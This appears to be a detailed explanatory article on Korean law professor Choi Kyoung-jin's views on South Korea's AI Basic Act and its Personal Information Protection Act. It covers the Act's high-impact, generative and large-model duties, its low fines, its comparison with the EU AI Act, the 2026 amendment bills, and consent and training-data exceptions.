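# Choi Kyoung-jin on Korean AI law and the AI Basic Act

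## Who Choi Kyoung-jin is and the two laws he works on

Choi Kyoung-jin (최경진) is a professor of law at Gachon University in South Korea. English-language sources also spell his name Kyoungjin Choi and Choi Kyung-jin. He is president of the country's academic society for AI law, and he chaired the committee behind the 2023 revision of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's general data protection law. His recent work covers both PIPA and the AI Basic Act, the country's general statute on artificial intelligence, which some translators call the AI Framework Act. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

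In *기술 대혁신 시대, 법은 무엇을 '패치'해야 하나* ("In an age of great technological change, what should law 'patch'?"), Choi (2026) dismissed the choice between regulation and promotion as an outdated dichotomy. The piece, published on 8 September 2026, was the first in his column for the news site ZDNet Korea. He wants law both to open up the future and to protect people, and he matches the AI Basic Act to the first aim and PIPA to the second.

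Lawmakers usually make rules only after something has happened, and Choi thinks there is a good reason for that, since a law made too early tends to restrict innovation before anything else. But he thinks a minimum of legal groundwork for foreseeable change should be in place beforehand, just as people earthquake-proof buildings before an earthquake and back up data before a crash. He wants that groundwork to put institutional design that makes innovation possible ahead of punishments and bans, and to give citizens remedies they can use when something goes wrong. He also thinks PIPA has to change because consent alone cannot govern the way data now flows, and he rejects the idea that protecting data and using it trade off one for one.

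This is a prologue, so it sets out a programme and makes few proposals. It calls the general choice false, but somebody still has to decide how large a model must be before its developer owes the government a risk report, and what a company pays for ignoring that duty. The AI Basic Act contains many such decisions, and they do favour one side or the other.

### Offices and books

Choi has a master's degree from Duke University, a doctorate from Sungkyunkwan University and a New York law licence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law Elects Professor Choi Kyung-jin*. The OECD's profile *Kyoungjin Choi* describes his book 전자상거래와 법 (*Electronic Commerce and the Law*), published in February 1998, as the first professional book in Korea on the legal side of e-commerce.

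The PIPA revision is the only Korean legislation that Choi clearly helped draft. The OECD page calls the body he chaired a "Drafting Committee"; the biography printed under his column gives it a Korean title closer to "revision research committee" and credits him with directly designing the privacy rules of the data age. A government bill came between the committee's draft and the enacted law. *개정 개인정보 보호법에 관한 시론적 고찰* (Kim, 2023), a law review article by a researcher at the privacy regulator, covers that bill and assesses two of its additions, a right to have one's data transferred and a set of rights over decisions that a fully automated system makes about a person. Choi's biographies don't credit him with particular clauses, so the revised text is poor evidence of his personal views.

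At Gachon he directs the Center for AI·Data and Policy. He is a past president of the Personal Information Protection Law Association and now heads both the Korean information law society (한국정보법학회) and the Korea Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. The OECD and *Kyoungjin Choi*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), also list him as chairman of the Korea Association of Personal Data Professionals. These posts are platforms for research and comment and carry no power over legislation, though the people who hold them can move on to roles closer to that power. Ko Haksoo was president of the AI law society from 2020 to 2022, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *Ko, Haksoo*, and went on to chair that commission, which is the privacy regulator.

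Choi's second consecutive term at the AI law society runs from 23 December 2024 to 22 December 2026. As of early December 2026, press reports had named no successor.

He has roles at three international bodies. He has long served as a Korean government delegate to UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that prepares model laws and conventions on international trade. This role is the closest of the three to drafting, because governments negotiate texts there, though a delegate speaks for a government. At the OECD he belongs to the expert group on AI, data and privacy and to an expert community on cross-border data flows. The Asia Business Daily described him as Korea's representative there, but the OECD lists him under "Academia", which would make his role advisory. He also has an advisory role at APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, as a member of an expert committee on e-commerce.

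His books moved from contracts and consumers to data and then to AI. After the e-commerce volume, he published *Consumer Law* (2013), *Data Economy* (2017), *Data Ownership* (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Standard Form Contract* (2021) and *Data and the Law of Obligations* (2022). In 2024 he published one book on AI law and another on PIPA. He published AI와 개인정보 (*AI and Personal Data*) in 2026.

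Choi's largest recent project is 인공지능의 법과 정책 (*Law and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*), a textbook by 34 authors that he edited. Bang (2026), in *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술*, printed Choi's introduction to it. In the introduction, Choi complains that AI students rarely learn about the law that will apply to their systems, while law students debate rules for a technology they don't understand. The first part of the book is therefore technical, running from the history of AI through the transformer (the design behind today's language models) to hallucination, bias and explainable AI. The second covers ethics, democracy, inclusion, national policies and the ways law regulates AI. The third covers contract, tort, copyright, patents, privacy, competition, tax, labour, criminal law and several other fields, ending with judges and trials. The fourth contains case studies on self-driving cars,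 medical AI, AI cover songs, military AI, shipping, and AI agents that plan and act by themselves. Each chapter carries its author's name, which Choi describes as a principle of responsible authorship. The first chapter, for example, is by the head of the state's AI Safety Institute, and its contents are not Choi's positions.

### The AI Basic Act

*South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the Act back to a 2021 bill that ran into trouble around the April 2024 general election. Members of the new National Assembly then proposed their own AI bills, and a subcommittee merged them in November 2024. The Forum counts 20 bills in circulation by that point, though the usual figure for the merger is 19. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, attributes five of the 19 to the governing party and twelve to the opposition,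 and lists the other two as joint bills.

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, in the weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, his 2025 outline for the IAPP, Choi notes that the Act still drew overwhelming support from both sides. It was promulgated on 21 January 2025, with a year to prepare before it took effect. Choi counts it as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's.

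Much of the Act promotes AI rather than restricting it. In the official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles, covering subjects such as training data, start-ups, data centres and skilled workers. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten, six of which (Articles 31 to 36) set out the duties of businesses. An amendment promulgated two days before the Act took effect also promotes AI. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the matching decree, which the government approved on 14 July, covers priority for AI products in public procurement and help for people who have trouble getting access to AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region among these people.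 This partly supports Choi's description of the Act as a law that opens up the future.

The duties fall on two kinds of "AI operator": developers, who build and supply AI, and deployers, who offer products or services that run on a developer's AI. People who only use those products have no duties under the Act. A company can have several roles at once. In an example from Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a firm that builds its own generative AI and offers loan screening with it is both developer and deployer. The Act applies to foreign companies if their activity affects the Korean market or Korean users, but it excludes systems solely for defence or national security.

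An operator has specific duties only if its AI belongs to at least one of three classes.

*High-impact AI* has to pass two tests. It must operate in an area on the statutory list, and it must be capable of significantly affecting human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the list in full:

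- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan assessment
- transport
- public-sector decisions that affect citizens, such as eligibility for services
- student assessment up to secondary school
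- any other area that the government adds by decree

Choi counts eleven areas and the ministry ten because only Choi includes the last item, which allows the enforcement decree to add areas. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* notes that the decree, which fills in the details the Act leaves open, added none. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, which reported the ministry's announcement of 21 January 2026, a system is not high-impact if a human intervenes in the final decision. On that reading, a bank may have no high-impact AI if a loan officer decides each case after seeing the AI's score.

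*Generative AI* means systems that produce text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. The definition isn't limited to a list of areas, so it covers an ordinary chatbot.

The third class covers very large models. Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at a total of 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) over the whole of training. The IAPP commentary gives this figure "per second", which would make it a measure of speed instead of a total. The model must also apply cutting-edge technology and carry a risk of broad and significant effects on people's fundamental rights, so a developer could exceed the computing threshold and still argue that it has no duties under this class.

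| Class | What the operator must do | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Check in advance whether the system belongs to the class; notify users beforehand; run plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users; provide human oversight; keep records for five years | A fine for failing to notify users; a corrective order for missing safety measures |
| Generative AI | Notify users beforehand; label output as AI-generated; make labels on deepfakes clearly recognisable | A fine for failing to notify users; a corrective order for missing labels |
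| Models that meet the computing threshold and the two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life; run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents; send the results to the minister | A corrective order |

An operator that can't tell whether its system is high-impact may ask the minister for a ruling. The explanation plan has to cover the main criteria behind a result and an overview of the training data, as far as the technology allows. A logo or on-screen notice is enough to label output that stays inside a service, but stricter rules apply once the user downloads or shares it. For output that isn't a deepfake, an invisible watermark can be enough if the service also tells the user.

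In the wording that the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, operators "shall endeavor to conduct an impact assessment" of how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. This is weaker than the firm duty that summaries often describe, and Choi's own outline calls it an "obligation". The incentive to do an assessment is commercial, since government agencies must give priority to products that have gone through one.

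Large foreign operators with no address in Korea must also appoint a domestic representative. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, any one of four triggers is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, an average of a million Korean users a day over three months, or an earlier fine for defying a corrective order.

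The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces these rules and can investigate, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a practice. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,700 US dollars at the Forum's conversion), and companies can be fined for only three things: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying the ministry's order. A developer that skips the risk assessment for a very large model is therefore fined only if it ignores an order that the ministry issues after an investigation.

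The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will investigate or fine companies only in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. In the meantime, a help desk advises companies and keeps their questions confidential. The grace period was still running in December 2026, so the ministry had not yet begun normal enforcement of these duties.

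In 2025 Choi described the Act as a distinct approach that combines minimal regulation with promotion, and he noted that the decree and guidelines might still make it stricter. On the main points, the decree made it less strict. It left the list of areas unchanged and added two conditions to the computing threshold, and the ministry postponed the fines.

### The Personal Information Protection Act

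PIPA dates from 2011 and regulates how organisations collect, use, store and destroy information about people. The official text, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), gives its aim as protecting individual freedom and rights, and through them human dignity. PIPA affects AI developers before the AI Basic Act does, because it applies to any personal information in their training data, which they need long before they have a product to label or classify. Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026) explains that the main obstacle is a general ban on using personal information beyond the purpose for which it was collected. Developers can avoid the ban by anonymising or pseudonymising the data (removing or replacing whatever identifies a person), but companies have long complained that video, voice and images often lose too much of their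 training value that way. A bill with an exception for AI development cleared a National Assembly committee on 14 May 2026. The privacy regulator had also acted against an AI company by February 2025, eleven months before the AI Basic Act took effect, when it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible PIPA breaches. PIPA's penalties can also be much larger. Under an amendment that takes effect on 11 September 2026, described in Shin & Kim's *개정 「개인정보 보호법」 시행 및 추가 개정안 관련 동향* (2026), repeated or serious data leaks through intent or gross negligence can cost a company up to 10% of its total revenue. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the highest fine in the AI Basic Act.

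## The AI Basic Act: high-impact AI, the EU comparison and the case for amendment

The fines in the AI Basic Act are low by design. Choi, who had testified on the bill in September 2024, explained why to the *Asia Business Law Journal* in February 2025. He said that Korea looked at two main models, the EU's AI Act and American self-regulation (Yap, 2025, *韓国型AIにおけるバランス調整*, "Balancing Korean-style AI"). It couldn't easily copy the United States, because it is weaker in AI and has a different legal system. Korean law is closer to the civil law of continental Europe, but there were fears that rules as strict as the EU's would hold back the domestic industry. So Korea passed a general law like the EU's but milder, which left companies a good deal of freedom to develop AI their own way.

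In his IAPP analysis, Choi presents the Act as a new legislative example for countries that want to follow neither the US nor the EU. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on AI in social security, Yang Seung-yeop also reads the Act as a mixture of the two models that leans towards promoting industry.

Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is more critical of the Act. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as a less strict imitation of the EU law. The EU needed a uniform law to set common rules across its single market, but Korea had no such need. In Park's account, the science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority into AI, and it had to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

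Choi and Park mostly agree about what is in the Act. Choi himself says that its concepts and duties draw on EU law, among other international work, and that its definition of an AI system resembles those of the EU and the OECD. He and Park disagree about whether anyone chose this combination on its merits. The best evidence for Choi's side came later. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, reports in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the EU postponed its own rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring to December 2027. A country worried about overburdening a smaller AI industry can cite that delay. But the EU kept the duties themselves, so the delay is little evidence of whether they are worth having.

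### Deciding what is high-impact

To be high-impact, a system must be used in a listed area and be capable of significantly affecting people. Choi told a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025 that the problem was the uncertain meaning of "high-impact" and "significant impact", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

The ministry has since published a guideline on the significance test. Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'"), another column from Hwawoo, lists the test's factors: the scope, severity and frequency of the risk, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a human really intervenes. The column illustrates the test with two recruitment tools. A tool that corrects typing errors in CVs only assists the people who decide, while one that scores and ranks applicants in practice determines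 who is rejected.

Lee Keun-woo reads the guideline on human involvement more narrowly than the ministry's January announcement, which seemed to exempt any system with a person involved in the final decision. If a recruiter just adopts the AI's ranking, a human name on the approval form is unlikely to help the company, and a process consisting only of an "approve" button may serve as evidence that the human check was a formality. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) ("How far does high-impact AI extend?") reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said at a seminar in November 2026 that the criteria for such cases still need to be clearer. Kang also asked whether setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically counts, since the Act names only hiring and loan assessment as examples of judgments that weigh on a person's rights.

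Choi says the Act addresses this uncertainty by letting companies ask the minister for a ruling. The minister can consult an expert committee, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary of the draft rules by the law firm Baker Botts. But the company has to do its own review first. Lee Keun-woo warns that a reply takes considerable time and that the ministry can extend the wait, so a company has to allow for it in its launch schedule. The ministry's free help desk gives advice but does not rule on the question.

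By late September 2026 the help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the duties to notify users and label AI output, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) ("Gaps in interpretation all over the AI Basic Act"). The article also found continuing confusion over high-impact AI. Enquiries are a rough measure, since even a well-drafted new law attracts questions. But these suggest that Choi's complaint covered only part of the problem, because nearly half concerned notification and labelling, and labelling applies to every chatbot and image generator.

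The Act now sets out safety measures and a softly worded rights assessment for operators of high-impact systems. Choi notes that the national AI committee, which the president heads, can add more measures, so operators could face stricter rules without a vote in the Assembly.

### A hiring tool under both laws

Choi compares the Korean and EU laws on three main points. First, the EU Act prohibits some uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparative table (2025) lists eight, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, and no explicit prohibitions in the Korean Act. Second, the EU Act gives each participant in the supply chain its own duties, whereas the Korean Act defines developers and deployers separately but gives them mostly the same duties. Kum Sun Kim, a lawyer at Microsoft Korea, told Yap that this left it unclear which company has to do what. Third, EU fines can reach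 7% of worldwide annual turnover, while the Korean maximum is 30 million won.

The 7% figure is a little misleading for most companies, because it applies to the prohibited practices. For a fairer comparison, suppose a Korean firm with an annual turnover of 1 trillion won develops software that scores and ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers in Korea and the EU.

In Korea the firm is a developer. Hiring is on the statutory list and the tool ranks people, so the tool is probably high-impact unless recruiters make real decisions of their own after seeing the ranking. The firm has to review this before it sells the product, then notify users and put the safety measures in place.

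The EU AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk in Annex III. There are exceptions for minor tasks, which would probably cover the typing corrector, but under Article 6 they don't apply to any system that profiles people. A ranking tool is therefore high-risk even if the recruiter reads the ranking carefully. The seller must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, and put the CE mark on the product. According to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, the Korean Act has no equivalent of either. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the EU lets sellers of hiring tools do the assessment themselves.

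Suppose the firm never sets up any risk management. Under Article 99 of the EU Act, the maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the firm's 1 trillion won turnover is 30 billion won, which is the higher figure as long as a euro costs less than 2,000 won. In Korea, the ministry must first investigate and issue an order. Only if the firm defies that order can it be fined, up to 30 million won, a thousandth of the EU maximum.

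| | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a recruiter making the final decision | Can take the tool out of the high-impact class, if the involvement is real | None, because the tool profiles people |
| Check before sale | The firm's own review, with the option of asking the minister | Conformity assessment and CE mark |
| Maximum fine for having no risk management | None at first; 30 million won for defying an order | 30 billion won |
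| When the duties apply | Since January 2026, though the ministry is holding back most fines until at least January 2027 | From December 2027 |

As with the risk plan, failing to provide the explanations, human oversight or records is not among the three breaches that Choi lists as leading to a fine. Lee (2026) counts four in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, but the fourth is the leaking of sensitive information by members of the AI committee, which is unrelated to a company's duties.

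There is a decent argument for issuing orders before fines. If nobody can say for certain whether a system is high-impact, it seems unfair to fine a company for guessing wrong, and an order lets it fix the problem and pay only for the repair. An order to suspend a product could also hurt a company far more than any fine. But the Act sets the same 30 million won fine for defying that order, and a firm with 1 trillion won in turnover would almost certainly lose more by withdrawing a successful product. A company that expects no inspection also has little financial reason to write a risk plan.

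Beyond fines, the EU and Korean laws differ on who must be told that AI is being used. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Korean Act requires notice to "users". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, summarises the Act's definition of a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. When the firm sells its ranking tool to a car maker, the user is the car maker, which presumably knows what it has bought. The Act has a separate term, "affected person", for someone like the job applicant.

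The car maker may not owe the applicant notice either. Lee Kwang-wook points out that using AI for internal work doesn't by itself make a company a deployer, and that the notice duty has an exception for purely internal use. Kang raised the same problem at the November seminar, using the example of a bank that builds its own loan-screening AI. The bank's product is the loan, so it could argue that it never "provides" AI to anyone and has no duties under the Act. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang wasn't claiming that this reading is correct, and wanted lawmakers to rule it out. Applicants who don't know that AI was involved can't easily challenge what it did.

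### The amendment committee and the decree

On the day of the February 2025 hearing, two months after the Act passed, the AI law society that Choi heads set up a committee to study amendments. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* (2025) reports that the committee had 65 experts in five subcommittees, and that Choi chaired the general subcommittee. They were to examine the Act's scope and duties, "rationalise" its investigations and sanctions, and draft special provisions to support innovation. A ministry official told the newspaper that the government had chosen to pass the law first and fix it later, and that the society was trying to clarify terms such as "high-impact".

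This is slightly at odds with the praise in Choi's IAPP analysis, though a person can admire a law's general approach and still want its wording fixed. It is unclear whether the committee published its proposals. Its aims suggest what the society thought needed work, but they don't establish what Choi would have changed. "Rationalising" sanctions could mean raising or lowering them, but it probably meant lowering them, since the newspaper tied the project to complaints that the Act regulated too much.

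Choi had thought the enforcement decree might make the Act stricter. The ministry missed its own target of June 2025 and released a first draft on 8 September, according to Lee. A formal 40-day consultation on a version that included the grace period began on 12 November. Choi has made no known public statement on either the draft or the final decree. In his September 2026 column, he notes that the Act is in force but doesn't discuss the decree, so it is not known whether he welcomed the loosening.

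The CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, objected in *Views on Proposed Enforcement Decree for South Korea's AI Law* (2025) to the draft's rules on transparency, on deciding what is high-impact and on impact assessments. At the hearing in February, the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association had asked for a grace period of two to three years. He was also worried that the ministry could inspect a company based on a single complaint, which could come from a competitor, The Asia Business Daily reported. In a December 2025 survey cited by Lee, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The figure doesn't distinguish companies that found the rules impossible to understand from those that hadn't looked at them yet.

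### Too vague, too weak, or protecting the wrong people

ITIF makes industry's case in the most detail. It approves of the Act's national strategy and most of its industrial policy, but thinks the regulation threatens both. It first objects that the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. ITIF would limit the term to machine learning systems whose parameters are "unknown to the provider or user".

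This objection is weaker than it looks, because the definition creates no duties unless a system also belongs to one of the regulated classes. A sales forecast in a spreadsheet therefore carries no duties. A spreadsheet formula that scores loan applicants might, and it's hard to see why it should be exempt, since a simple formula can cause someone to be refused a loan just as a neural network can.

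ITIF has a stronger case when it criticises the duties for high-impact AI as process-heavy. It wants each ministry to set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field, and the national standards institute to design tests for them. The hiring firm could have every plan and record the Act requires and still sell a tool that marks down women, and a test of results would have a better chance of catching that. Someone would still have to decide which measure of fairness the tool must meet, and ITIF leaves that choice to the ministries. ITIF would also take away the national AI committee's power to push regulatory changes on ministries. Choi disagrees, and considers the committee's coordinating role crucial because AI now spans personal data, copyright, health care and defence.

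Rights groups, by contrast, object that the Act is too weak. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international digital rights network, complains that the bill had only two subcommittee review meetings and that no lawmaker defended citizens' safety and human rights. It calls the Act part of a global "race to the bottom". This criticism is hard to reconcile with Park's view that activist groups helped push Korea towards an EU-style law, unless they influenced the law's structure but failed to get the contents they wanted. The absence of prohibitions in the Act and the size of its fines are consistent with that explanation.

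The rights groups' best point is about redress for victims. In January 2026 people could use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Lee points out that the AI Basic Act would do nothing for the people in those pictures beyond requiring a label. She adds that xAI could be fined for leaving the label off, but on Choi's reading this could happen only after xAI ignored an order. Other Korean laws punish people who make sexual deepfakes. According to ZDNet Korea, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, makes the broader criticism that the Act doesn't cover compensation in enough detail. Jeong wants lawmakers to work out how the Act connects with existing damages law and insurance, but doesn't conclude that Korea needs more rules straight away, and would have the government first assess the social and economic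 effects of any new regulation. Choi calls in a column for remedies that citizens can really use, and the Act falls short of that standard.

Park makes a different criticism, and it is the most damaging to Choi's framing. Where Choi wondered whether the decree and guidelines would make the Act stricter, Park argues that they changed whom it protects. In Park's reading, the Act began as a safety law that required developers and deployers to protect affected persons. Under pressure to lighten the burden, the ministry left the statute unchanged but used its rule-making to turn the Act into something closer to consumer protection for "users", a group that includes businesses further down the supply chain.

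In the hiring example, the regime Park describes requires the developer of the ranking tool to protect the car maker rather than the rejected applicant. Yet the car maker is a large company that decides how to use the tool and may have more control over the outcome than the developer. This approach narrowed the Act's reach, as industry wanted, but Park thinks it put responsibility in the wrong place. Stricter rules of the same kind, with bigger fines, would protect the car maker more but do little for the applicant.

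### The 2026 amendment bills

Assembly members have been trying to amend the Act almost since it took effect. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* ("From managing high-risk AI to easing labels on its output"), counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. By 7 August, seven had gone to the science and technology committee and two were still at the public notice stage. Two of the nine directly concern Choi's reading of the Act.

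Ahn Cheol-soo, of the conservative People Power Party, proposed dividing the labelling duty. Developers would mark AI output in machine-readable form, and companies that build services on their models would add a label that people can recognise. The proposal supports Choi's observation that the Act gives different companies the same duties, and it would bring Korean law closer to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which makes a similar division. It also fits the action plan of the government's national AI committee, which calls for amendments to fix the structural problems that Park describes. A separate bill from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would drop the label where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours. Many of the help desk's questions concern notices and labels, so these modest bills might make more practical difference to companies than a new definition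 of high-impact AI.

The other bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party, would add AI that significantly affects decisions about workers' placement, tasks and personnel management to the high-impact list. It also covers people who provide labour without being employees. The EU's list already includes much of this. Lee Keun-woo thinks that performance reviews and promotions may already count under the Korean Act, because it mentions hiring only as an example, but Kang told the November seminar that it is unclear how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring.

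Jeon's bill would settle which area such systems belong to, which resolves half of Choi's 2025 complaint. The other half would remain, because the new entry has its own test of "significant" effect and companies would still have to guess what that means. Adding an area to the list also would not make a warehouse worker a "user". An employer that builds its own shift-allocation system and uses it only on its own staff could make the same argument as Kang's bank, that it does not provide AI to anyone.

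In November 2026 the national AI committee adopted a framework that puts the AI Basic Act at the centre of future AI legislation and sets principles for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws. Its vice-chairman said that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly, according to the Electronic Times' *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026). The framework gives the committee a role close to the coordinating one that Choi wanted for it in 2025. It also makes the Act's flaws more important to fix, because other laws will now follow its terms.

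## Personal data in AI training and rights over automated decisions

On 24 September 2024, three months before the AI Basic Act passed, Choi told the National Assembly's science committee that Korean AI needed three special exceptions for training data. These would let developers train on original personal data in a secure setting, use copyrighted works without asking first, and get licences for public data that agencies keep closed. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reported the hearing.

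### The three exceptions

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try something under relaxed rules, for a limited time and under supervision. Korea already had one, but Choi said it mostly eased market-entry rules and did little about outright prohibitions. PIPA's ban on using personal information for a new purpose is one such prohibition. The exception he proposed would let a developer use the original data, or train on it in a secure environment, within limits compatible with PIPA.

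His description of the existing sandbox looks too harsh in hindsight. *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), a statement from the privacy regulator, notes that the scheme has let companies use video and voice data containing personal information to develop self-driving robots and prevent phone scams, though only for two to four years. Kwon Eun-gu (2026), a patent attorney at Hwawoo, describes a more delicate case in the column *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*. In May 2026 the science ministry approved an AI system for treating severe trauma. Its operators may film in the resuscitation room, where many patients are unconscious, without prior consent, provided they seek it afterwards and remove identifying details. Kwon points out that patients, pedestrians and people on the phone never applied to join these experiments. Although the company stays liable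 for damages, these people bear the privacy risk, as they would under Choi's version.

In 2024, a developer who wanted to train on copyrighted works needed the rights holder's permission or had to hope that a court would accept training as fair use. Choi seems to have objected on practical grounds, because it is unclear whose work a model is learning from. He proposed that developers collect and use works without consent and pay a low but reasonable price afterwards. Authors and publishers would lose the power to refuse and would bear the risk that the price is too low. It would also be impossible to know whom to pay if nobody can tell whose works went into a model. A flat levy shared among authors could avoid this problem, but it would pay them by formula, whether or not anyone had used their work.

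Choi said one reason agencies don't release useful public data is that it contains personal information. Under his licensing system, the state would evaluate a company and, if it passed, let it train on the data and take over the basic responsibility for it. If the resulting service exposed or generated personal information, the company would be liable. This is probably the best worked out of the three proposals, because officials would no longer have to withhold records for fear of being blamed for a leak. But the licence would also remove the protection that officials' caution about releasing records provides, and the company's liability would help people only after their records had been exposed. A start-up with no assets may not be able to compensate them.

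The head of LG AI Research also wanted light rules, and told the hearing that his company was already building checks on copyright and personal information because it depends on customers' trust. Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University, thought the bills contained too little regulation. He wanted them to specify who must comply, what each must do, and where people can complain when AI affects their rights. Choi's licence for public data partly meets the first two demands, since it makes the company doing the training responsible, but none of Choi's three proposals, as reported, included a place to complain.

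### Why consent is not enough

Choi has long doubted consent as a basis for using personal data. In *4차 산업혁명 시대의 개인정보보호법제 개선방안*, Choi (2017) called for reform of the consent rules, more provisions for lawful and harmless use, and a middle category of anonymised data. The 2023 PIPA revision, whose committee he chaired, moved in the same direction. It let companies use data without consent where a customer could reasonably expect it, for example under a contract, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach*. In his September 2026 column, Choi adds that the pressure is growing because bigger models need more training data and AI agents collect deeper and broader information about the people they act for.

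Chatbots provide a good argument for his position. In *개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* ("Does AI training on personal data always need consent?", 2026), Hwang Hye-jin, a lawyer at the Korean firm DLG, notes that what users type can include other people's personal information. Someone who pastes in a colleague's letter can agree to the chatbot's terms, but the colleague never sees them. Kim Do-seung, a law professor at Jeonbuk National University, argued more bluntly in November 2026, according to ZDNet Korea, that a state or society does not act responsibly by merely telling companies to be good at obtaining consent.

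Korean law already allows personal data to be used without consent in several ways, and the Assembly has added another. Hwang explains most of them, and *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a report from the state-funded Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), covers the use of public sources.

| Legal route | What a developer can train on | Main limit |
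|---|---|---|
| Additional use, Article 15(3) | Data collected for a related purpose, such as chats used to improve the same chatbot | People must be able to expect the use, and it must not unfairly harm their interests |
| Legitimate interests, Article 15(1)6 | Publicly available personal information | The developer's interest must clearly outweigh people's rights |
| Scientific research, Article 28-2 | Pseudonymised data, including for new products | The data must not identify anyone unless combined with other information, which the company stores separately |
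| AI development, from 9 March 2027 | Original data that the company collected lawfully for another purpose | The privacy regulator must approve each case |

Choi's column also raises two problems that none of these routes solves. One is how to remove a person's data from a trained model. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, none of which holds one person's record, and deleting the record from the dataset afterwards does not change them. Retraining without the record works but can be extremely expensive. "Machine unlearning", which tries to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data, is hard to verify.

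The regulator's chair, Song Kyung-hee, has chosen a less demanding approach. In an August 2026 interview, Money Today's *Song Kyung-hee* (2026), she promised a right to delete personal data used in training but would not require machine unlearning in every case. She gave priority to filtering and fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model responds). A filter can stop a chatbot from printing someone's phone number, but the number may still be in the model. If the developer publishes the model for download, anyone can run it without the filter.

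The other problem is how the law limits the use of pseudonymised and synthetic data. Kim Hyun-kyung, in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, explains that under PIPA a company should use anonymous data if that serves its purpose, and pseudonymised data if it doesn't. Pseudonymised data still relates to real people, so companies must separate access rights and keep logs of its use. Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, can also raise legal problems. The program usually has to learn from real records first, which needs its own legal basis, and a synthetic patient with a rare disease in a small town may closely match a real one. Choi raises these problems in his column but doesn't resolve them.

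### The exception for AI development

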